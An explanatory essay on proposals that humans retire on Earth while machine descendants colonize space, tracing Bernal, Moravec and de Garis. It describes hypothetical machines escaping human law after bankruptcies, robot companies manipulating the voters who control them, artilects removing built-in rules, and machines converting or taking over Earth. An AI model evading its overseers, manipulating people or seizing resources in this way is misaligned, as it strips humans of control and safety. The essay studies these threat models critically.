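# Humans retiring on Earth while machine descendants colonize space

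## What is the arrangement, and where does the idea come from?

Several writers on the far future have imagined that intelligent machines will spread through space while humans stay on Earth and live without working. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this most plainly in *The Age of Robots* (1993). In his forecast, robot companies do all the farming, manufacturing and research. Human voters tax the companies, distribute the money as a pension, and keep lowering the retirement age until it approaches birth. Machines that voters no longer control build, trade and redesign themselves across the rest of the solar system. Moravec called the human side of this arrangement "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

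A retirement arrangement has three parts. The first is a division of territory, in which humans keep Earth and machines take the rest of space. The second is a means of support for the people who stay, since they would not work but would still need food, housing and medicine. Writers have proposed taxes, dividends and goodwill. The third is a reason to expect the first two to continue. This is the hardest to supply, because the machines would in time be far stronger and richer than the people they support, who could do little to enforce the arrangement. Writers have looked for the reason in laws built into the machines, in property rights, in how little the machines would lose by leaving one planet alone, and in any curiosity or affection the machines might have for their makers.

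The term "machine descendants" covers both intelligent machines and people who have turned themselves into machines, as long as a writer regards them as humanity's successors.

The arrangement differs from even a gentle human extinction. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that once artificial creatures can live much better lives than ours, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. He does not defend force or suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last could live out its time in comfort, with artificial progeny for company. Those last people might live much as Moravec's pensioners do, but no humans would come after them. The arrangement also differs from a merger of humans and machines, in which everybody changes and no unaltered population remains to be supported,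 and it differs from space settlement led by humans, in which ordinary people do the colonizing and have no second party to divide the territory with.

### Bernal's version

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), more than sixty years before Moravec, J. D. Bernal started from human-led settlement and arrived at something very like a retirement arrangement. Bernal was a crystallographer and a Marxist, and this short book was his first. He treated humanity's struggles with inanimate nature, with the body, and with its own desires and fears separately, assuming in each case no progress in the other two. He combined them in the last two chapters, "Synthesis" and "Possibility", and the division between Earth and space follows from that combination.

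Bernal started with ordinary people in space. He pictured colonists building hollow globes about ten miles across, mostly from asteroids and similar debris. Each might hold twenty or thirty thousand people, who would travel freely to other globes and to Earth. Part of his motive was to capture more of the sun's energy, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of it and he considered the rest wasted. Earth would no longer have to grow so much food, and could return to a more natural state for people who preferred it that way.

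Bernal then imagined changing the colonists themselves. In the chapter on the body, he tells what he calls a fable about an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and chooses to live on as a brain, supplied with fresh blood and with its nerves connected to instruments. Bernal thought such a life was preferable to death and in some ways better than life in an ordinary body, since a civilized worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in his food.

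A person of this kind is much better suited to space than an unaltered human. Bernal pointed out that someone who has shed most of the body needs little oxygen or food, and so has no use for a globe full of air. Eventually these beings would do best with no organic material at all. He imagined minds that run on very little energy, communicate by something like radio, and have sense organs scattered at great distances. They might perceive years or centuries of past and future as we perceive the present moment. They would organize machinery for discovery instead of production, and adjust their own feelings to suit the work. Bernal admitted that he could not predict how changes to the body would affect the mind, and that the effects might wreck the organism.

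Up to this point, the story could apply to everyone. The pressing question for Bernal was whether all of humanity would develop this way or only part of it.

He expected a split partly because of how evolution works. He thought that one promising line generally expands, sometimes at the expense of the others, while the rest stay as they were, just as more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He expected a split even though many aristocracies have risen above the common people and the gap has always closed. He argued that the old aristocrats differed from other people only on the surface and were not themselves advancing. He thought an aristocracy of scientists would keep advancing, and that once its members began to alter their bodies, there would be a physical barrier as well.

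A split would also be easier than dragging the whole population through the change, and would avoid much of the struggle and some of the hostility. Bernal guessed that the scientists, technicians and people who thought like them would make up about ten per cent of mankind. The rest, given peace and plenty, might well let these "fanatical but useful people" get on with it. They would understand how much had changed only when they could no longer do anything about it.

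Bernal also took the case against a split seriously. Scientists depend on the rest of humanity for a growing number of routine laboratory workers and for first-class minds to work on theory. Nobody can tell which infants will become geniuses, so finding those minds requires educating the whole population. Scientists also feel that they belong with everyone else, and they resemble other people outside their work. Bernal thought nobody would be more shocked than they would to hear that they were creating a new species. He also knew of no precedent for a new type emerging from within a single society, which mankind had virtually become.

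Bernal judged that in 1929 the forces against a split were stronger, but he expected that to change. Scientists would come to administer large funds, and their institutions might become almost independent states, whose experiments outsiders would be less and less able to judge. He expected this under a secure Soviet state and doubted that capitalists would let a scientific corporation grow so rich. That political forecast now looks wrong, but his point about dependence is still useful because later writers replace his scientists with machines. Moravec's companies automate their own research, so they need neither laboratory workers nor gifted children as recruits. If the successors are machines from the start, dependence on other people no longer holds back a split, and fellow feeling does so only if somebody builds it in.

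Bernal presents leaving Earth to the old mankind as an alternative to killing them. He feared that one world might not have room for both them and the better organized beings, who would then feel obliged, in self-defence, to reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the better organized beings lived in space, the old mankind could keep "undisputed possession of the earth", and the inhabitants of the heavens would regard it with "a curious reverence". He adds that Earth might become "a human zoo", with managers so clever that its inmates never learn that they are there for observation and experiment.

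Bernal thought this should please both the scientists, who wanted knowledge, and the humanists, who wanted a good life on Earth. He was clear about how territory would be divided and fairly clear about how humans would be supported, by experts who run the world as "an efficient food and comfort machine". He said less about why the arrangement should last. In his account, people stay content, partly because their rulers know how to keep them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom", and the rulers stay interested in them. He did not say what would happen to the people in the zoo if their rulers lost interest, and unlike Moravec's retired humans, they have no vote over the machines that feed them.

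Bernal gave his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of occurring. That estimate covers the whole transformation of humanity into one or more new species, and he gave no separate figure for the reserve or the zoo. He showed no calculation for the even chance or for the ten per cent, and these odds have held up less well than his reasons for and against a split. In a foreword of November 1968, he wrote that the closing chapters "need most alteration".

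A more recent alternative to Bernal's brain in a machine is an upload, a copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". An upload has no living tissue, so it needs no air or food, and anyone with enough hardware could run it faster or copy it.

### Four ways it could end

Conversion is the end of a retirement arrangement, when Earth's matter and energy, or its people, are put to machine use or turned into machines. It might happen through seizure, prices humans can't afford, competition among the machines, or the free choice of the people concerned.

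In a seizure, machines take what they want from Earth, either out of hostility or because they ignore who lives there. In a forecast by Moravec, recorded by Elon University, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space without a supervisor, where it becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The wildlife plunders local materials to make more machines, which is a serious problem for Earth's "retirement community of pampered humans". Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, expected the fighting to start earlier, among humans, over whether to build such machines at all.

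People could also lose the Earth without anybody breaking a law. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe how wages could fall below what a human needs to live. Software is quick to copy, so as long as a digital mind earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another. Copying continues until wages drop to the cost of one more mind, and with natural resources scarce by then, that may not be enough to keep a human alive. Retired people do not live on wages, so the fall would not hurt them directly, but a vast population of machines would be bidding for the same land, energy and materials, and a fixed pension would buy less and less. A public pension fund might also come under strain. Shulman and Bostrom expect the growing population of digital minds to have a practically insatiable claim on transfer payments.

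Competition among machines might end the arrangement even if most of them wished people well. A machine that leaves a rich planet alone gives up resources that a less scrupulous rival can use. Bernal imagined his globes competing for sunlight and asteroid matter, though he thought the pressure would drive some adventurous colony out to the stars. Moravec expected a harsher outcome, in which a machine in space that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably become their food, with its matter, energy and useful thoughts reorganized to serve another machine's goals. If he is right, a machine that chooses to spare Earth can protect it only while that machine survives.

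Voluntary conversion could, without any conflict, leave hardly anyone on Earth to retire, if people decided one at a time that life as a machine is longer or more interesting. Moravec would let anyone leave who gave up legal standing as a human being. Bernal supposed that most people would be happy to keep their bodies, arts and religions. In practice, this ending may be hard to distinguish from the economic one, because someone who can afford to live as an upload but can't afford to keep living in a body has little real choice.

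### The better-use argument

Apart from the ways humans might lose the Earth, there is an argument that they ought to give it up. This better-use argument claims that resources should pass to whoever would produce more value with them. Shiller measures that value in well-being and argues that the effort, land, energy and raw materials that keep humans alive "could be more effectively spent" on artificial creatures with better lives. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being out of resources. They imagine that the energy which sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. If energy were scarce, they think, this would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds. By that measure, keeping a whole planet for retired humans is wasteful. The idea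 has a root in John Locke's philosophy of property. His *Second Treatise* of 1689 held that land which its holder leaves to waste is open to others who will work it.

Locke started from the premise that God gave the Earth to mankind in common. A person comes to own a piece of it by mixing his labour with it, but only as much as he can use before it spoils. Even fenced land counts as waste if its grass rots or its fruit goes bad unpicked, and anyone else may then take it. Locke also wrote that someone who gets more from ten enclosed acres than a hundred wild acres would supply has in effect given ninety acres to mankind, and he thought the true ratio was closer to a hundred to one than ten to one.

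Locke's doctrine is narrower than the better-use argument. He objected to owners letting things perish uselessly, not to owners using them clumsily. He did call land left wholly to nature waste, which could count against Bernal's Earth if it runs wild. But the taker must also leave "enough, and as good" for others, and Locke was describing land that still lies in common. Where communities have agreed on their borders and property laws, those agreements govern. In a country such as England, nobody could enclose even common land without the other commoners' consent.

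Locke made an exception for great tracts of land whose inhabitants had not joined the rest of mankind in using money. He wrote that these lay waste and were still common. Many readers have concluded that he meant to justify taking land from Native Americans because they used it inefficiently. Smith (2018), in *One Body of People*, finds good reasons in the text of the *Second Treatise* to reject this reading. Like the Native Americans in this dispute, retired humans would be earlier occupants whose use of the land looks wasteful to more productive newcomers.

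## How did Moravec expect it to work, and to end?

Bernal's contented humans depended on the goodwill of the experts who ran the Earth. Moravec gave his retired humans more to rely on: a vote, a tax on the robot companies, and laws that the companies would want to obey. He expected this arrangement to work for a while, and described in some of his writings how it would fail.

Moravec based his dates on an estimate in *After Life* (1989) that a computer would have to carry out a billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions per second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a personal computer would match the brain in about forty years. Charles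 Platt's *Wired* interview *Superhumanism* (1995) quotes Moravec as expecting that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

### The pension

Moravec started from the problem of how money would circulate once robots did the productive work. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people move into services, until almost everyone works to entertain other people. Today, workers in the productive industries spend their wages on services, which returns money to the people who provide them. Robots would buy no entertainment, so money would pile up in the industries, and in the extreme case their warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could pay for.

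The owners of the industries would still collect profits and could spend them on services, as feudal lords did. Moravec doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would tolerate a small class of hereditary owners. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert in the US government, to give every citizen stock in the automated industries, but he gave more attention to Social Security, the American state pension. Social Security moves money from workers to retired people, and he expected general taxes to subsidize it once the baby boomers retired. Taxes on robot companies could then pay for a growing share. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Blair that the system would next retire people whom automation had shut out of work, one age bracket at a time, from the oldest down to the newborn. Moravec said he had come to support redistribution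 despite his "free-market reflexes". He saw no point in paying people to work harder when their best work could not compete with a machine's.

A robot company needs no trained workers, so any country with land and raw materials can attract it by offering lower taxes. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec treated this as an opportunity for poor countries and a restraint on greedy ones, since heavy taxes would drive companies away. But the same competition could push taxes down everywhere until they no longer covered the pensions. Moravec told Blair that the scheme would need "a little bit of human collusion", with international rules that make a robot company pay taxes to the people of whatever country it settles in.

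Moravec pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as evidence that people could live well without working. Foreign workers there, paid with oil money, do what robots would do in his scheme. Citizens have free health care and education, and either undemanding government jobs or welfare. He thought most of them seemed happy simply to live their lives. His other model was Switzerland, where most people work, but generous welfare and Italian immigrant labour spare them the most unpleasant jobs. He thought their comfort helped 23 independent-minded cantons live together peacefully through severe disagreements. He also thought instinct had prepared humans well for idleness, because a hunter-gatherer in a good location can collect several days' food in an afternoon.

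These examples support his claim that people can be content without struggling for a living. They are much weaker evidence that those people would be safe, because foreign workers in the Gulf have less power than the citizens they work for, whereas Moravec's robots would be far more capable than the humans they support. He named one danger to the Gulf states, neighbouring countries full of poor and discontented people, and Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990. The retired humans could also face danger from their neighbours, the machines in space.

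He also expected prosperity to remove most of the instinctive causes of violence. In a July 1993 exchange preserved in the Extropians Digest (1993), a mailing list for technological optimists, Robin Hanson objected that people are already richer than the ancients could have imagined, and they still fight. Moravec replied, without offering evidence, that civilization makes people work so hard that they react as if resources were scarce, and that tribal villages don't go to war in good times because they have nothing to gain by it.

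### Laws that companies want to obey

The voters who set the taxes are all human. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, and he called it one of the very few advantages humans would keep. He had few qualms about holding superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because a human slave has inherited needs that a master must suppress by force, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys serving. He compared such robots to the worker castes of social insects and to self-sacrificing mothers. Two years earlier, in *The Universal Robot* (1991), he had been less confident, predicting that robot slaves would make more and more decisions for themselves and slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

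Moravec took his method for making companies obedient from his designs for household robots. In these designs, some programs choose actions and much simpler ones mark the results as good or bad. If the robot bumps into something, a conditioning module marks the result as bad, and the robot becomes less likely to repeat whatever led to the collision. A more advanced robot can learn from simulations, so it stays away from a real staircase after simulating a fall.

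A robot company would work the same way on a larger scale. Immensely powerful reasoning modules would make its plans, and small conditioning modules would determine what it wanted. People would write the law into the small modules. Moravec imagined something like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, but much longer. He suggested including all of corporate law, with protections for human rights and numerical weights to settle conflicts between provisions. A company built like this would not want to cheat. It might still find "creative interpretations" of the law, so people would have to tune the companies for a while until they followed its spirit. After that, he expected the companies to be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

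An accident, an unforeseen interaction or a malicious person could still produce a rogue company. Moravec therefore added police clauses, which would make lawful companies act together against a rogue by refusing to serve it or, if necessary, by force. He also added antitrust clauses, which would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors. Voters could punish a company with fines, restrictions or dissolution, and hire other companies to enforce the penalty.

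Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

The police clauses can work only if most companies stay lawful when one of them goes wrong. Splitting up large companies helps, because a single failure then affects a smaller part of the economy. But all the companies carry the same core law, so a mistake in that law would be present in every company at once.

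The companies might also influence the voters who are supposed to control them. Moravec expected companies to compete for jaded customers by building detailed models of human psychology and steering people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes and decide what goes into their core law. He did not discuss what would happen if a company used these methods to sway an election. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) repeats most of the scheme nearly word for word but leaves out the passage about manipulation, along with Albus and the examples of the Gulf and Switzerland. Owning the companies would give people little extra control. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a magazine article about Moravec's later book *Robot*, describes them as "owned only nominally by people".

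All of this depends on people being able to build machines that want to obey the law. Moravec's examples of willing servants, insects and mothers, do little to show that people can, because evolution shaped their motives and nobody chose them in advance. The builders of a robot company would have to turn written law into motives and find the loopholes while they could still correct the company. Moravec granted that the robots would be "a moving target", but he expected the tools for controlling them to grow more powerful too.

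### The escape clause

The built-in laws would bind companies but not people, and Moravec thought some people would want to become machines. In one method described in *After Life*, a robot surgeon copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, removing each layer once its copy works, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on the machine. A person who had done this could keep growing and become very dangerous. If voters banned the change, Moravec expected some people to make it in secret, with ugly confrontations when others found out. If voters allowed it without limits, transformed people might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

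Moravec's compromise was a "radical escape clause". People on Earth could improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal standing as a human being, their pension, their vote, the protection of the corporate police and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they would receive complete freedom and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space. Earth would neither help them nor interfere with them again. Moravec thought voters might allow a small hedge, in which one copy of the person would stay on Earth, altered to prefer staying, while another copy left.

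Funding emigration removes dangerous people from Earth, but it also adds to a population in space that no human law controls. Moravec expected space to develop faster than Earth's tame economy, so stronger neighbours might routinely absorb those who arrived late. Some emigrants might negotiate the terms of their absorption before leaving. He compared them to graduating students meeting recruiters, or to Faust inviting bids for his soul.

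### How people lose their protection

The companies go into space for ordinary business reasons. Robots make common goods so cheaply that there is little profit in them, and a company's biggest expense is its taxes. To pay those taxes, it has to keep inventing products that its rivals don't sell. This requires large and sometimes dangerous research facilities, which voters tax heavily on Earth. Space has plenty of sunlight and a vacuum that suits machines very well. A company can send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid to build a facility of almost any size from local material.

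At first this does no harm. The research division sends designs home and receives news about the market, and its parent company still answers to voters on Earth. Trouble starts when the parent goes bankrupt, as some companies must in a competitive economy. The division is still motivated to obey the law, but it has no customers and pays no taxes, so the law rarely applies to anything it does. It also keeps redesigning itself without voters directing the changes, and the law matters less and less. Moravec called these orphaned divisions ex-companies and grouped them with the ex-humans who took the escape clause as "Exes".

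Retired humans lose their protection at this step. The law binds companies that sell to humans, because they need human customers and because voters can adjust the companies' goals, but nothing binds the Exes. No company has to rebel for this to happen. The competition that stops any one company from dominating Earth also causes the bankruptcies that release machines from human control.

If lawful companies really would be happy to die for the law, as Moravec assumed, voters could require every division in space to shut itself down when its parent company failed. Moravec did not discuss this remedy. It might prevent ex-companies if it worked every time, but it would not address ex-humans, whom Earth has promised to leave alone.

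He had some hope that the Exes would behave well. He expected ex-companies to keep much of corporate law, and ex-humans to remain decent, since he saw no reason anyone would choose to become a psychopath. An Ex might often redesign most of itself but rarely change its core principles, which he compared to a nation's constitution. Reputation would matter too. Exes could live indefinitely and remember billions of others, so a known cheat would have trouble finding partners.

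This gives Exes a good reason to be honest with one another, but it protects people on Earth less, since they would have little to offer as trading partners. An Ex that harmed them would damage its reputation only if other Exes cared about humans. The core principles could also change over time. Moravec expected Exes with less effective principles to die out, and he called Darwinian selection "the final arbiter" of what survived.

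### What happens to Earth

*The Age of Robots* ends with the evolution of the Exes and does not say what becomes of Earth. The 1994 version also leaves the question open. In both, Moravec suggests that the companies' police clauses could grow into a defence of the whole planet, but he does not say how long it would hold.

Hanson suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future, a peaceful socialist Earth and ruthless competition in space, and had simply put them in different places. Moravec replied on the Extropians' mailing list that in "the easiest future" the robots take over as soon as they can, and biological life is finished. His own scheme "holds the fort a little longer". He wrote that Earth's "wimpy welfare system" could not make much progress against the wild machines outside, but was organized well enough to defend the planet temporarily.

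He then posted the beginning of the next chapter of the book he was writing. In it, the Exes spread through space, claiming raw matter as they go. An Ex behind the frontier is surrounded by neighbours, so it can't expand and has to make better use of the matter it already holds. The Exes turn solid matter into computing machinery, which they make smaller and faster until the whole region is one web of computation, or "cyberspace". Eventually the cyberspace expands at close to the speed of light, reaching each place as soon as any warning could. Earth, at the centre, "can hardly escape the transformation". The tame robots that guard it are helpless because the expanding cyberspace changes the material they are made of.

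Moravec told Platt much the same story in 1995. He described a sphere of cyberspace inside a shell of robots, "expanding outward toward Earth". He thought the robots would seldom fight each other, since fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the pieces. Platt explains in his own words that the machines in space would eventually be tempted to use the planet for their own purposes, but Moravec's quoted comments leave little doubt that he agreed. He did not think humanity would last long under these conditions, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". Platt adds that the machines would be so far beyond human understanding that people would not know what had happened to them. Moravec put the probability of his overall projection at 50 percent or more, but gave no separate figure for the loss of Earth.

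Moravec's other writings show that he added the retirement late. *After Life*, which he adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, contains no pension and no built-in corporate law. He was disappointed by the thought that people would stare stupidly at their machines as the machines explained new discoveries in baby talk, so he proposed that people move their minds into machines. He also wanted to include the minds of other large-brained animals, such as dolphins and elephants, and to store the genetic information of simpler creatures. The article ends with a civilization that combines all the life of the solar system and spreads outward, "converting nonlife into mind". By 1993, he had made this transformation optional and provided for those who declined it.

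*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes a universe of computation without giving Earth a separate fate. But at a 1993 NASA workshop on the essay, Moravec suggested that the machines might make a deal with humanity, in which they would get all of Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and give people an improved artificial world to live in. Earth would then be converted by agreement, whereas in his mailing-list chapter the wave overwhelms Earth's defenders. The workshop notes do not cover what would happen if people refused.

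By the time of *Robot* (1999), Moravec openly treated human retirement as temporary. He promised a comfortable retirement "before we fade away" in his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*. People could persuade tame superintelligences to protect and support them "for a while", as some children look after elderly parents, but the future would belong to the wild ones. He thought humans should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

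Geraci and Robinson, writing in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, find a religious pattern in this kind of forecast. In some Christian accounts of the end of the world, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction. Humanity's comfortable retirement has a similar place in Moravec's story, before a "Mind Fire" of pure thought spreads across the universe. The resemblance may help explain why he found the ending so cheerful, but it does not make his forecast wrong. His argument rests on taxes, bankruptcies and competition, and a reader can test each of those separately.

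### Preservation in simulation

Moravec told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and that they would no more mean human extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents. He also expected the machines to keep a version of the human world running as a simulation, because it would take so few of their resources.

In the mailing-list chapter, Moravec estimated that a human mind would fit into fewer than 10^15 bits of storage. He allowed a thousand times more for the body and its surroundings, which makes 10^18 bits per person and about 10^28 for the world's population. He compared this with the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a sphere of matter can hold, which is proportional to the sphere's mass times its radius. He put the limit for a lump of matter the size of a human body at 10^45 bits, so the material of a single body could in principle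 hold the world's population 10^17 times over.

Nobody knows how to build anything close to that limit, but the argument doesn't depend on reaching it. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec assumed only that every hundred atoms could store one bit. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms, so it could store 10^54 bits. A city of a million people takes 10^24 bits, which leaves room for 10^30 such cities. These figures cover only storage, and running a simulation would also take energy and computing time. Even so, if he is roughly right, the machines could keep a copy of humanity using a tiny fraction of what they would gain by taking Earth apart.

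Moravec had two kinds of preservation in mind. In one, the cyberspace records Earth as it consumes the planet, and people carry on without noticing any change. The robots that failed to protect them may carry on too, "defending a simulated Earth of simulated biological humans". In the other, the machines trace atomic events backward from the evidence that remains, until they can rebuild people who died long before. This is a much bolder claim, because it requires enough evidence about each person to survive. Moravec assumed that sufficiently powerful minds would find it. He also thought these minds would simulate the past so many times that our own experience is almost certainly one of the simulations.

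Whether preservation counts as survival depends on what a person is. Moravec thought that a mind is a pattern, and that it survives if the pattern continues on other hardware. Someone who thinks a copy is a different person would say that everyone on Earth dies and is replaced by people who resemble them. Moravec also expected the machines to produce artistic variations and completely fictional versions as well as faithful ones. Even if an exact copy of a person would be that person, as his view implies, an altered one may not be.

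People preserved in the simulation could also stay human only if a more powerful mind was willing to support them. According to *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an upload would do badly if it had to earn a living among the machines. It would waste resources simulating a body and translating its surroundings into familiar sights and sounds, like someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, it would have to replace these parts of itself one at a time, and Moravec concluded that what remained would no longer be human.

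Moravec's retired humans had a vote and a claim on the companies' taxes. In the simulation, they would instead depend on the machines' interest in them, like the people in Bernal's zoo. Moravec told Platt that the machines would be curious about humans for the same reason that humans are curious about the origins of life on Earth. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he expected less interest, comparing human concerns to those of bacteria, which people think about individually only once in a long while. He expected the machines to be so powerful that even this little attention would be enough to replay the whole of human history.

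## Why did de Garis expect war instead of separation?

Moravec expected voters on Earth to pay people who wanted to become machines to leave the planet, and then to ignore them. Hugo de Garis, a former theoretical physicist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, expected people on Earth to hunt them down. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that the central question of twenty-first-century politics would be which species should be dominant, and he called for a world conference on it. *The Artilect War* (2001), a book-length draft, developed the prediction into a story about a war that kills billions. A shorter 2008 conference paper with the same title changes some of the story but still includes the war.

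De Garis used the word "artilect" for an artificial intellect far above the human level, and he tried to calculate how far. He assumed that by about 2020 engineers would store one bit on a single atom, and that each atom could switch in a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. A handheld object has about 10^24 atoms, so it could make roughly 10^39 or 10^40 switches a second. He estimated that the brain processes 10^16 bits a second, based on 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and about ten bits a second per connection. The artilect would therefore be about 10^24 times faster, and one the size of an asteroid would be faster still. Commercial memory chips were still far from one bit per atom in 2020, and de Garis accepted that speed alone would not make a machine intelligent. His political argument doesn't depend on these numbers, only on the machine being one that people could not defeat.

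### The three camps

Cosmists want to build artilects. A person lives for about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and will never see or understand much of it, but an artilect might. De Garis expected this prospect to become a religion for people who could not believe in the older ones, because it offered them a god that was compatible with science and that they could help build. He also thought evolution had made people too curious to leave artilects unbuilt. Cosmists accept the risk that artilects might exterminate humanity. The most fanatical would value one artilect as much as a trillion trillion human beings, an extreme version of the better-use argument.

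Cosmism would also get help from people who had no interest in its philosophy. De Garis expected household robots, teaching machines and talking computers to become the world's largest industry, and he thought its owners would not give up their life's work to calm the public. Armies would be even harder to stop, because he expected China and the United States to become rivals, and neither could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. Public opposition would only make military laboratories more secretive, and they might begin to prefer recruits with Cosmist opinions.

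Terrans want to forbid artilects, chiefly because nobody could be sure that artilects would let humans live. People kill mosquitoes without malice, and an artilect might regard people the same way. De Garis gave the Terrans a technical argument from his own work. He thought engineers could build something as complicated as a brain only by evolving it, which means changing its circuits at random, testing the results, keeping the best and repeating the process. This can produce a circuit that works without anyone understanding how, so the builders could not predict an artilect's behaviour from its structure. Testing it in the factory might itself be dangerous, because the machine could outgrow its testers during the test.

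For the same reason, de Garis had no faith in built-in laws like those Moravec wanted to give his robot companies. He called Asimov's laws naive because further rounds of evolution would produce circuits that nobody had planned, and a clever enough artilect could remove its rules.

Many Terrans would also feel an instinctive horror of anything so unlike themselves. They would resent the Cosmists for risking the lives of billions of people without their consent.

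Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some hope this would prevent the conflict, since there would be no separate race of machines to fear. But de Garis thought Terrans would see a Cyborg as an "artilect in human disguise". He calculated that even a cubic millimetre of artilect material would process information billions of trillions of times faster than the brain around it. In his view, a mother who added a grain of it to her newborn baby would in effect have killed the child, because almost none of its thinking would then be human.

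"Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," de Garis wrote, and he admitted choosing the names of the two main camps to favour his own. He asked readers to imagine a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. This would have made the bacteria safer, but Beethoven would never have existed. In an essay from the same year, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he said he was both a Cosmist and a Terran, but he considered human extinction a smaller tragedy than a universe in which nobody built artilects.

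De Garis's prediction of war troubled him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might blame him for billions of deaths. He kept building artificial brains because he expected them to be useful and fairly harmless for another thirty or forty years, and he publicized the danger so that people could stop the Cosmists if they chose to.

### Cosmosia

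De Garis offered his story of the war as speculation and invited readers to invent better ones. It begins with machines in ordinary homes that get noticeably cleverer every year. People grow uneasy but put up with them until something goes badly wrong, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. Governments then try to ban any machine above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries refuse because their economies depend on the industry, but they give in after further accidents and perhaps embargoes, until nearly every country is Terran.

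In de Garis's scenario, the Cosmists go underground, and a secret society of rich and brilliant members sets up a colony in space. He considered having them found a state on Earth, as the Zionists did, but the Terran countries could destroy it in a single nuclear attack. The colony, which he called Cosmosia, would probably be in the asteroid belt or beyond the outer planets, because the stars are too far away for this century's rockets. It would need only a few hundred people. They might pose as asteroid miners, or as a religious order that lives by mining, which would explain why none of them ever comes home. The organizers would admit members a few at a time and might secretly drug them to find out their real opinions.

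Behind this disguise, the colonists build artilects and weapons. The weapons have to be small enough to hide, so de Garis imagined engineered plagues that attack the human brain, or tiny self-copying machines that eat all the plants. The colony keeps them secret until the Terrans discover what it is doing. If the Terrans then threaten to destroy the colony, the Cosmists reveal that they can retaliate. The two sides might deter each other for a while, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

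This is close to a retirement arrangement. Humans hold the Earth, where robots below the legal limit of intelligence do the dull and dangerous work, and the superior machines are elsewhere. Earth would not even need to tax the superior machines. But the Terrans have no reason to believe that those machines will stay away.

De Garis thought the standoff would probably end in war. If the Cosmists won, they might come back and kill the survivors, or ignore Earth and get on with their work. If the Terrans won, they would suppress research even more brutally, but the idea would survive and another secret society would eventually try again. He expected the Cosmists to win in the end, perhaps after several such wars.

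De Garis's account of the fighting is inconsistent. In the main story, a few hundred colonists design a weapon better than anything on Earth. Later in the draft, he says the Cosmists probably would not escape, because billions of people on Earth would out-invent them and build a missile that could accelerate faster than a human crew could survive.

The estimate of billions dead is also weak. De Garis plotted the deaths in three conflicts, from about one million in the Napoleonic Wars, through the First World War, to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War, and extended the line to the end of this century. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and he left out the decades since 1945, in which no war has killed as many people as the Second World War.

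### Why distance does not help

De Garis did not assume that artilects would be hostile, and he thought they might well find Earth dull and leave the solar system. But the Terrans could not count on this, and artilects able to leave could also come back. His Terrans therefore tell the Cosmists that Terran fears "will not be reduced with distance". They would forbid anyone to build artilects anywhere, and would destroy any colony that declared independence.

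The 2008 paper puts more weight on timing. The Terrans can hope to beat the Cosmists only while the Cosmists are still human, before artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist, so they have to strike first. In this version there is no colony, and the war starts before anybody has separated. The Terrans seize control of a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists, who have read the same arguments and armed themselves, hit back at once.

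In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) described a similar problem between states. War harms both sides, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. One reason he gives for their sometimes failing is a commitment problem, in which such a settlement exists but one side cannot trust the other to keep it. In a preventive war, for example, a state attacks a rival that is growing stronger. It attacks because the rival has no way to bind itself now against using its new strength later, not because of the growth alone.

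*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to a state that is about to build superintelligence and argues that its rivals might attack before it succeeds. The Terrans face a harder problem, because a government can at least make promises about its own future conduct. The Cosmists' promises would be worth very little even if every Cosmist were honest, since they would be made for artilects that do not exist yet and that, according to de Garis, their own builders will not understand.

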